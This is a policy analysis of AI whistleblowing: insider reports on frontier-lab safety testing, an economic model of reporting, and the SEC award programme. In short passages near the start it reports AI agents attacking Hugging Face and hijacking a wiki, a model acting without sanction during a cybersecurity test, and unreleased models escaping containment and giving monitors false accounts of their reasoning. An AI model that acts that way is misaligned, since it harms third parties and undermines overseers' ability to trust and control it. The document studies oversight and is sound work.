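In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three critics of the company. Independent researchers revealed another incident, in which agents hijacked a German-language wiki. OpenAI had reportedly known about it for months, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), while Koch puts the delay at weeks.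 OpenAI itself disclosed some later cases, including some involving US and Australian government websites, and eventually alerted more than 100 organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found at least one comparable incident through its own testing. It reported unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test. Officials who run their own tests can find some problems without a tip.

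The Hugging Face attack became public quickly, but that is weak evidence of how soon a deficient biology test would. A hacked organisation has its own logs and an obvious reason to complain, while a weak biology test leaves no one in that position. The wiki incident is closer to the problem a regulator faces, because people at OpenAI knew what had happened but the public did not, and outsiders had to find it themselves.

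Officials acted after the incidents were in the news. Around the end of September, California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. An insider may have prompted either one, but there is no public indication of this. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Critics thought this was too little time. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says he was the company's technical contact for that investigation.

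### Warnings that named no violation

Two of the most prominent statements by AI insiders in 2026 are missing from the nine cases because neither identified a test, or a promise or rule that a company had broken.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two of his former colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly said much the same while still at Anthropic. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. One senior Democrat disagreed with Coxon and said that people who make extreme predictions usually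 lose credibility. Lau and colleagues note that Coxon also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The charge is serious, but it contains nothing the Attorney General could check against a company's framework.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports on internal debates at both companies, which more than two dozen sources described in November. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first, according to the sources. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.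 Anthropic replied that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even if that harms its own interests.

These sources were much better placed to give a tip than Coxon was. If one of them had reported that a particular test had shown a model faking its reasoning, and that the company had left this out of the summary of internal risks it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, an official could have asked for the test record and compared it with the summary. The sources may well have known such details, but they gave the press an overall judgement about danger. That may matter a great deal to legislators, but it is hard to investigate. In the days after Coxon's post, the heads of both companies endorsed a slower pace of development, although it's difficult to say how much the post influenced them.

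### What nine cases can support

| Case | Alleged or admitted fault | Who raised it | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Trial without the safety board's approval | Former employee | Press |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests squeezed into a week | Unnamed employees | Press |
| OpenAI's flagship models, 2025 | Tests cut from months to days and run on earlier versions | Unnamed insiders | Press |
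| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | No model card at release | Outside readers | Public |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Safeguards missing, on the strength of proxy tests | Watchdog group | Public |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Conclusion lacked adequate support | METR | Developer, then public |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Evidence too weak to rule out misalignment | METR | Developer, then public |
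| OpenAI's test monitoring, 2026 | Poor supervision of models during tests | Two employees | Executives, then press |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Tests connected to the internet by mistake | The developer | Affected parties and public |

Insiders raised six of the nine cases, if METR's evaluators count as insiders. If the nine were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 30% and 93%. The last two cases in the table are also borderline, because they concern how tests were supervised more than whether the results were accurate. Without them, insiders raised five of the seven cases.

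The cases are not a random sample, and this is a bigger problem than their small number. Five involve OpenAI, three Anthropic and one Google, but these counts are a poor guide to which company tests worst. Anthropic lets METR read internal reports and discloses some of its own lapses, and several people from OpenAI have talked to reporters. A company with loyal staff, documents that give little detail and no outside reviewers might not appear in the table.

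The table also contains no allegation that a developer falsified a dangerous-capability score or chose settings to lower one. AIWI mentions a similar allegation, that Meta submitted a specially optimised version of a model to benchmarks instead of the publicly available one, but those benchmarks ranked performance rather than safety. The lack of allegations of rigged safety tests could mean that nobody has rigged one, or that somebody has and the few witnesses kept quiet.

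One reason the last column includes no regulators is that, in the older cases, no authority had the job of enforcing test promises. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied when insiders described the Bing trial, the week of tests on GPT-4o and the shortened schedule of 2025, so journalists were the obvious people to tell. Tips to regulators may also be confidential and therefore missing from the public record. All sixteen anonymous cases in AIWI's collection reached the public through journalists, but AIWI worked from public sources and could not have included a confidential report to a government office.

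Insiders have reported AI companies to regulators about other matters. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, went to the FTC after finding that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft later updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. In 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC about the company's restrictive agreements with staff. The strongest result came from the car industry, where a Tesla employee's reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles, according to AIWI. Those regulators could already order recalls and knew what counted as a defective car.

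No tip to a regulator about a frontier developer's safety testing appears to be public, though some may exist. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to produce an annual report, beginning on January 1, 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about reports from covered employees. The annual report should give the first count that doesn't depend on leaks.

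## What an insider risks and gains by reporting

Suppose an engineer discovers that a manager gave outside testers the customer version of a model, which refuses most of their questions. She could complain to the manager, write to the state Attorney General, talk to a journalist, look for another job or do nothing. Economists model such choices by comparing expected gains with expected losses. Few people make the comparison that explicitly, but it helps show which policies might change a decision.

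### Weighing up a tip

In a simple version of the model, the engineer reports if

D + q(M + A) > pL

D is the value the insider places on doing her duty, whatever comes of it. M is the value she places on getting the violation corrected. A is the award that some authorities pay a whistleblower, usually a share of the money they collect because of the tip. She gets M and A only if the authority acts, which has probability q. With probability p, the company identifies her and retaliates, and she loses L, which includes pay, equity (shares in the company or rights to them) and standing among her colleagues.

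Awards raise A. Legal protection lowers L by restoring her job or money, and may lower p if it deters the employer. Anonymity also lowers p. An authority that people trust to act raises q, which makes both the correction and the award worth more to her. Policy probably influences D least, since D depends on her character.

Here is an example with invented figures. An engineer who reports a violation could lose $600,000 in equity, $400,000 in pay while out of work, and standing she values at $200,000. She thinks there is a 50% chance of these losses and a 20% chance that the authority would act. She values doing her duty at $150,000 and correcting the violation at $1 million.

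| Change | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | $600,000 | Stays silent |
| Award of $300,000 | $410,000 | $600,000 | Stays silent |
| Chance of action doubles to 40% | $550,000 | $600,000 | Stays silent |
| Both the award and the better chance of action | $670,000 | $600,000 | Reports |
| Chance of retaliation halves to 25% | $350,000 | $300,000 | Reports |
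| The law restores her equity | $350,000 | $300,000 | Reports |

An award of $300,000 would be 30% of SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation, which is the highest percentage the SEC pays. It would add only $60,000 to the insider's expected gain, because she probably won't receive it. Other policies would look better with different starting figures, but a small award from an authority that seldom acts is unlikely to persuade many people to report.

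### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied how real whistleblowers weighed these gains and losses, to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 data fields. They gave a range where the evidence was unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the retaliation rate is given as 57–67%.

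At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) appeared to have a moral motive, and the other four cases were unclear. Many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge and 27% had a financial motive, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Retaliation was usually harassment (27–37% of all cases) or unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

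The whistleblowers faced three deterrents at similar rates: social pressure (at least 47%), fear of retaliation (at least 43%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (at least 40%). A law that only punished retaliation would therefore do little about the social pressure or the doubt.

The most serious limitation, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that a sample of successful cases can't show how people who report differ from those who don't. Colleagues who stayed silent may have had equally strong moral convictions. The lists also favour famous cases, which probably helps explain why only four people (13%) sought anonymity. Beri and Baker suspect that stress also affected people's judgement about whether to seek it. Two of the four later lost their anonymity.

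The sample is also so small that, even if it were perfectly representative, the true rate of retaliation could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. AI developers differ from many of the organisations in the sample. Government bodies account for 43% of the cases, and the most common field was intelligence, where a person who leaks secrets may go to prison. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, so a whistleblower there may have been harder to identify than one at an AI developer.

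### What drug-company whistleblowers went through

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they had identified in 17 fraud cases against drug makers, all settled between 2001 and 2009. The 26 were relators, people who bring a "qui tam" lawsuit on the government's behalf in return for a share of any money recovered. Of these, 22 had worked for the company they accused.

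Every relator denied that money was their motive for joining the suit. They gave reasons such as integrity (11 people), public safety (7), justice (7) and fear of being blamed (5). The simple model leaves out this last reason, although silence is also risky for someone who took part in the wrongdoing. This fear may matter less in AI, where the fines for deficient testing fall on the developer rather than its engineers.

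Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm that defends companies, doubted that money played so little part. It cited Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that was awarded $155.6 million from settlements in December 2010. But Ven-a-Care was a business, so its case is weak evidence about employees. Kesselheim and colleagues themselves warn that people may have given the answer that sounded best.

Awards could matter even if the relators were sincere. Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a qui tam suit. The others filed one after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after encouragement from family or friends. An award can compensate someone who reports for other reasons, and it gives lawyers an incentive to take the case. That would fit the healthcare results of Dyck and colleagues.

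Eighteen of the 22 employees described pressure from the company, which ranged from harder sales territories and offers of money to threats and dismissal. At least eight called the financial consequences devastating. Thirteen of the 26 relators had stress-related health problems, and the cases lasted 4.9 years on average. The median payout was $3 million after tax and legal fees, but the prevailing view was that the money did not make up for the personal harm. Still, 22 of the 26 felt that they had done something important.

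| | Beri and Baker | Kesselheim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 26 relators in successful suits |
| Reported internally first | 50% | 18 of 22 employees |
| Suffered retaliation or pressure | 57–67% | 18 of 22 employees |
| Career afterwards | Harmed in 43–57% of cases | 2 of 22 employees still in the industry |
| Financial motive | At least 27% | Nobody admitted to one |

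Some of the 20 people who left the drug industry may have done so by choice, particularly those with the largest payouts. But all of these relators won, and people whose cases failed may have suffered similarly and received nothing.

### What AI staff stand to lose

AI staff often have a lot of money tied up in their employer. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44–57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Employees usually earn the right to equity over several years, so if they are dismissed they can lose several years' worth at once. The median payout in the drug cases would replace about five years of that total pay, ignoring tax and inflation.

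High pay can also make it easier to report. An engineer who has already sold some shares may be able to live without a salary for years, while a contractor who scores test answers may not last three months. The people best able to risk their income by reporting aren't necessarily the ones who saw the violation.

Another worry is finding the next job. Few companies train frontier models, and Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit. The drug industry has more employers, yet five of the relators said their old company had hurt their chances of working elsewhere. The best-known AI researchers may have less to fear, because companies compete hard to hire them, which gives them more bargaining power than an evaluator with an ordinary reputation. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million.

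Ganz and Koch point out that many technology workers in the US depend on their employer for a visa. If they were fired, they could have to leave the country, which would make it harder to pursue a claim for retaliation.

Staff estimate the risk of retaliation partly from what happens to colleagues. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, including Mikita Balesni, whose case Koch describes. Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. No public evidence suggests that any of them had contacted a regulator, but a colleague who believes Balesni will probably expect a tip to be at least as risky as speaking to those organisations.

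Another case at OpenAI is just as hard for colleagues to interpret. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues may never find out which account is right, and those with the most to lose by reporting may assume she lost her job for raising concerns.

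Anonymity may be harder to keep at an AI company than elsewhere. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare leaked news stories with records of who had seen the information. A confidential tip is safer from this kind of search than a leak, because it gives the company no article to compare. But if the Attorney General then asks for the settings of one test, and only three engineers knew them, the company can identify those three as suspects without any software.

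Some employees may also fear a lawsuit. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind in London are increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say. An employee who believes, rightly or wrongly, that such limits cover regulators has another reason not to report.

### Would a tip do any good?

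The other side of the comparison depends heavily on q, the chance that the authority acts. For a weak safety test, q is the product of several chances. Suppose the engineer thinks it 50% likely that the test broke a rule, 50% likely that officials would understand the evidence, and 80% likely that they would then pursue the case. Then q is 20%, the figure in the example above.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, they argued that existing laws protected people who reported lawbreaking, but that no rules yet applied to many of the dangers they feared. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have since made some deficient testing illegal, but an engineer may still not know whether her company's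 framework promised a particular test, or whether its model used enough computing power for the law to apply.

Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will happen the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. It is clearly an important deterrent, but Beri and Baker's data don't support ranking it first, since fear of retaliation and social pressure were about as common. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies have access to technical experts and reply by fixed deadlines. Their model is the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Three months is longer than the ten-week release schedule in the earlier example, so an authority that wanted to prevent a release would have to act faster.

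Insiders may also believe that they can do more good by staying. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that elite researchers are reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a government-commissioned report on AI workers' safety concerns. Sumability's short summary, *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag*, says that employees feared losing their influence if they spoke out.

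The hope of improving testing from inside the company is a stronger reason not to resign publicly than not to give a confidential tip, because a person who gives a tip can stay in the job. It also becomes a reason not to give a tip if the company is likely to identify her. An evaluator who expects to improve next year's tests may reasonably hesitate to risk that chance over one bad test this year, but she could reason the same way every year and never report.

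Loyalty may also discourage reporting. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who thinks her employer is more careful than its rivals might worry that a fine or a delay would help a less careful company. Beri and Baker found concern about the effect on the organisation in only two of their 30 cases, but it could be more common at companies whose staff joined because they wanted AI to be safe.

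### What surveys of AI workers have found

There is little survey evidence on how often AI staff have these fears. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by the firm Movchan Agency, which found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

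These answers fit the model, but the 82% doesn't show that most AI workers are hiding violations. It would include someone who didn't challenge a colleague's exaggerated accuracy figure, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than the people who test frontier models. Speaking up in a meeting is also a very different decision from contacting the Attorney General. The reasons workers gave for staying silent are probably more informative than the percentage.

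AIWI has developed a more relevant survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. Responses are anonymous, so AIWI includes questions about small details that only real employees should know, to filter out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. People who distrust their employer may be more likely to respond, or too frightened to, so the results could be biased in either direction.

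### Most people tell the company first

Regulators are seldom the first to hear about a problem. In the drug cases, 18 of the 22 employees first tried to fix the problem internally, and one of them went from the department head up to the chief executive. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports were internal, but at least 83% of the final reports went to someone outside. AIWI found that the people in all six of its named cases from technology and AI companies had tried internal channels first. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that, in its writer's experience as a journalist, sources usually turn to the media only as a last resort.

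Reporting a concern inside the company first is often sensible. The engineer may have misunderstood the settings, or the manager may have made an honest mistake and be willing to rerun the test. Complaints that the company resolves itself take up none of the regulator's time, and the tips that do reach the regulator are more likely to concern something the company refused to fix. In their answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least four companies say they protect staff who report internally in good faith without being certain of a violation.

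But an internal complaint takes time. Suppose the engineer notices the wrong version in week six of the ten-week schedule. She tells her manager, waits a week for an answer, appeals to a director and hears in week nine that the difference is too small to matter. By the time she finds a lawyer, the model is on sale. If she had gone straight to the regulator in week six, an official would have had about four weeks to ask for the test settings before release.

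An internal complaint also makes the insider easier to identify. Qui tam suits begin under seal, meaning the court keeps them secret while the government investigates. Kesselheim and colleagues found that this secrecy gave some whistleblowers little protection, because their earlier complaints had already made them obvious suspects. The internal channel may not be neutral. Transformer reports that OpenAI's runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

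Many people never get beyond this stage. In the drug cases, 12 of the 22 employees said their company had dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed. They persisted with their complaints, but the study could not include colleagues who received the same answer and gave up, and a regulator would never learn of those cases.

However, an internal complaint can become good evidence later. A dated email to a director shows that managers knew about the wrong version, which would make it hard for the company to claim it acted in good faith. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring during tests left that kind of record.

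Regulators could hear about problems sooner if insiders were able to ask a question before making an accusation. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office include an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Ganz and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service AIWI already runs that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The engineer could use it in week six, while she waits for her manager's reply, to ask whether it is normal to test only the customer version.

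## Paying for tips: the SEC whistleblower program

An advice service can help the engineer decide whether she has found a violation, but it won't replace her salary if she loses her job for reporting it. In finance, the United States has tried to solve that problem by paying for useful tips. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that their information helps it collect. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Beri and Baker borrow heavily from this program in their proposals for an AI whistleblower office.

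### From submission to payment

Suppose an accountant learns that her company has invented some of its sales. She reports the fraud using a form on the SEC's website, which she signs under penalty of perjury. She can remain anonymous and still qualify for an award only if a lawyer submits the form for her. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) advises people to be specific. A tip is more likely to reach an investigator if it names the people involved, describes particular transactions or points to internal documents.

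Her tip must be voluntary and original, as the SEC's rule defines those terms (eCFR, *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*). It is voluntary if she sends it before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority or a state attorney general asks her about the subject. It is original if the SEC doesn't already have the information and it comes from her own knowledge or her own analysis of public material, so forwarding a news article doesn't count.

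She may then hear nothing for years, because the SEC keeps its investigations confidential. If it wins a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice on its website and she has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff decide whether her tip led to the case and recommend a percentage, which she can ask them to reconsider. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, which may be much less than the sanction it announces. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified witnesses and helped draft subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected any money. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower* page, awards come from a special fund of collected sanctions, and harmed investors don't pay for them.

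In smaller cases, whistleblowers usually get the full 30%. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that it will pay the maximum when that comes to $5 million or less, meaning sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. It followed this presumption about 90% of the time in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had participated in the misconduct or profited from it.

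The accountant doesn't have to tell her company first, but the rules make it fairly safe to do so. If she contacts the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of her internal report. If the company investigates and then reports itself to the SEC, she also gets credit for whatever the investigation found. One whistleblower received more than $37 million in fiscal 2024 after persistent internal complaints led the employer to investigate and report itself.

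### Who sends tips and who gets paid

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two people sent more than 14,000 of the 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 in fiscal 2023, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out. Excluding their tips, the SEC received about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025.

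The newest award figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a blog post from a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awarded | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few large awards raise these averages a lot. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million, and the average for the other 45 was about $3.5 million. The totals also differ from what the SEC paid in a given year. In fiscal 2025 it paid $170 million, nearly three times what it awarded, presumably because much of the money was for earlier awards.

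Very few tips lead to a payment. In fiscal 2025, there was one award for roughly every 300 tips, excluding those from the two prolific senders. This ratio is only a rough guide, because awards usually come years after the tip and many tips have nothing to do with insiders. Even among the 323 people who applied for an award and got a final decision that year, only 48 (15%) were successful. Common reasons for refusal were that investigators had never received the tip or had not used it.

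About 62% of award recipients in fiscal 2024 were insiders, which in the SEC's usage mostly means current or former employees. The rest were outsiders, including investors, competitors and people who follow the markets. Only ten of the 47 awards relied even partly on analysis that someone could do with public documents, so at least eight of the roughly 18 outsiders must have qualified through facts they knew first-hand. AI policy groups that study system cards could in theory qualify through analysis, but the SEC pays only individuals, so a staff member would have to apply in their own name.

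Of the 47 paid whistleblowers, 27 caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination. The other 20 made a significant contribution to one that was already open, so even in a program designed to attract tips, more than 40% of the people paid had helped with an existing case.

The program also accounts for a fairly small part of the SEC's work. Awards in fiscal 2025 related to 31 cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, after a decline. These figures suggest that paid tips contribute to perhaps a tenth of the SEC's cases, though they come from different years and leave out tips that helped in smaller cases or earned no award. The 348 actions brought in about $1.1 billion. Even if whistleblowers had earned 30% of that, awards would have totaled only $330 million, so future awards will depend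 on whether enforcement recovers.

### Do tips improve enforcement, and do awards produce tips?

*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known study of what whistleblowers add to enforcement. It matches employee whistleblowing records obtained from the US government with SEC and Justice Department actions over misleading financial statements. The actions dated from 1978 to 2012, according to the law firm Proskauer, and JD Supra reports that 145 of them involved at least one whistleblower. The study compares these 145 with the rest, allowing for differences such as the number and type of violations.

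Compliance Week's *Study Whistleblowers Are Even More Costly Than You Thought* describes a working paper which found that penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long when a whistleblower was involved. The extra penalties came to more than $16 billion. Investigation and enforcement also took ten months longer on average, perhaps because whistleblowers gave officials more to investigate. The final journal version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues), also found higher penalties and longer sentences, and found that regulators began proceedings sooner. Both findings on timing could be true if cases with a whistleblower start earlier but take longer to finish.

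Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would lead to heavier penalties even without a tip, and the study could adjust only for measurable differences. Nearly all the cases also date from before the SEC began paying large awards, so the study is evidence that inside information is valuable, but it doesn't show that paying for it produces more.

Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021) addressed the second question in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, using suits under the False Claims Act. They found that stronger financial incentives led to more suits, and that the government joined a larger share of the suits and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares would probably have fallen. Dyck and colleagues' results for healthcare point in the same direction. In laboratory experiments, too, rewards make people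 more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a 2023 review by Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite.

Recent SEC data don't necessarily contradict this. The number of tips rose in fiscal 2025 while awards fell by three quarters, but people who sent a tip that year could not have known how small the year's total would be. Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that fewer people will come forward if the SEC keeps refusing awards. They may be right, but it will take several more years of data to tell.

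Awards could also prevent violations that no one would have reported, a benefit that a count of tips would not measure. A 2017 study by Jaron Wilde found that for at least two years after an employee whistleblower accused them, companies were less likely to misreport their finances than similar companies. The study covered accusations rather than awards, and some of those companies may have behaved better because regulators were watching them. Still, a manager who thinks an engineer might report a weak test has a reason to run a proper one.

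### How large should an award be?

The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati published a theory of the optimal award in 2016. As Beri and Baker summarise it, the award should be larger when the company gains more from breaking the law and when the whistleblower loses more by reporting it. The award should also be smaller than the fine. Otherwise an employee and the company could stage a violation, collect the award and share what is left after paying the fine.

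False reports complicate the picture. Givati's point is that they do most damage when they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose a company gains G by breaking the law and pays a fine S if the authority punishes it. Let r be the chance of punishment if it breaks the law, and f the chance of punishment if it obeys but someone makes a false report. The company does better by obeying if

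(r − f)S > G

An award helps by increasing r. If it also attracts false reports that fool the authority, it increases f, which cancels some of the benefit.

Suppose that using a weak biology test lets a developer release its model six weeks early and earn an extra $50 million. If r is 40% and f is 5%, the fine has to exceed $143 million to make the proper test worthwhile. An award can raise the chance of punishment, but a single $1 million fine under SB 53 would not deter this developer even if it were certain to be caught, because the fine is far smaller than the $50 million gain. The EU's maximum fine, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, would be more than enough.

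### What AI fines would pay

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act don't offer awards, but applying the SEC's percentages to their fines shows how large the awards would be. The engineer in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $600,000 and thought there was a 20% chance that the authority would act. If nothing else changed, she would need an award of more than $1.25 million to make reporting worthwhile.

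| Fine collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Enough for the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation of SB 53) | $100,000 | $300,000 | No |
| $3 million (one repeat violation of RAISE) | $300,000 | $900,000 | No |
| $5 million (five violations of SB 53) | $500,000 | $1.5 million | Only at 30% |
| $600 million (EU ceiling, $20 billion turnover) | $60 million | $180 million | Yes |

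If California copied the SEC's rules exactly, the award in the first row would be zero, because the SEC requires sanctions of more than $1 million and the penalty for a single violation can't exceed that amount. But the SEC combines proceedings that arise from the same facts. If a developer broke its framework and then published a false system card about the same test, the penalties could total $2 million under a similar rule, and the award could be as much as $600,000.

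Even that looks small next to the equity at stake. On the figures Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers, four years of equity would be worth roughly $1 million to $1.3 million at the median. An award of $300,000 would replace about one year of it, before tax and the lawyer's fee. A lawyer might not be interested either, since a one-third fee would be $100,000 for a case that could take years and end with nothing. That would be a serious problem in a program like the SEC's, where people who want both anonymity and an award need a lawyer.

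Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 10–30% unless the fines are very large. A higher percentage would help in the middle rows of the table, but it wouldn't be enough for a single violation of SB 53, because the engineer would still be $250,000 short even if she received the entire $1 million fine. To make awards matter, legislators would have to increase the fine, let prosecutors count many violations in one case, or find the money elsewhere. A separate fund could pay a minimum award, but the collusion problem would arise if the award were larger than the fine.

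In Europe the percentage could be much lower. If the EU imposed its maximum fine, a 10% award would be worth more than a century of the median engineer's total pay. The Commission may never impose a fine that large, but at 30% it would need to collect only about $4.2 million for the award to meet the engineer's price. Much higher percentages could have political drawbacks. Beri and Baker warn that a very generous program might strengthen companies' resistance to other rules, such as mandatory audits, and suggest introducing it gradually.

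The SEC's program also has a drawback for safety testing, because it pays only when a case ends in sanctions. Suppose the engineer reports the weak test in week six, an official calls the company, and the developer repeats the test properly before release. This is the best outcome for the public, but there may be no fine and therefore no award. If she waits until the AI model is on sale, the violation is more serious and the potential award is larger. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which partly counteracts this incentive, but a program for AI could do better by also paying for tips that lead to a verified correction.

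### Objections to paying whistleblowers

Some critics worry that money drives out moral motives. A person who would report a dangerous test out of duty may feel less noble, or look less noble to colleagues, if a payment is attached. The objection is important because most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have a moral motive. However, the experimental evidence that Beri and Baker cite for the objection is mixed.

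The objection is strongest for small awards. A $300,000 award adds only $60,000 to the engineer's expected gain. If the offer of money reduced the $150,000 value she places on doing her duty by more than $60,000, it would make her less likely to report. A $1.8 million award would add $360,000, so it would make her more likely to report even if she lost her sense of duty.

Whistleblowers who dislike the idea of payment can also report without seeking an award. The SEC's form asks whether they want to take part in the award program, and they have to apply separately for payment once the case is over. Colleagues may still suspect their motives. *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviews the usual objections to awards, including the fear that they would flood authorities with malicious claims, and finds little evidence for these objections in the American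 programs.

Platt argued in 2023 that the SEC has far too few people to sort its tips, with a team of 30 to 50 for tens of thousands a year. He also argued that private lawyers have taken over much of the sorting by deciding which whistleblowers to represent, with little public oversight. A lawyer who works for a share of the award will naturally prefer cases likely to bring a large fine, which don't necessarily involve the most dangerous violations.

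The SEC's own account suggests that running an award program takes a lot of work. At the end of fiscal 2024, its whistleblower office had 18 attorneys, plus managers and support staff. The attorneys spent much of their time assessing award claims, while a different office examined incoming tips. They received 396 new award applications that year, or 22 per attorney, and lawyers elsewhere in the agency reviewed their recommendations. If a small AI office copied this process, its few experts could spend their time debating award percentages instead of examining test settings.

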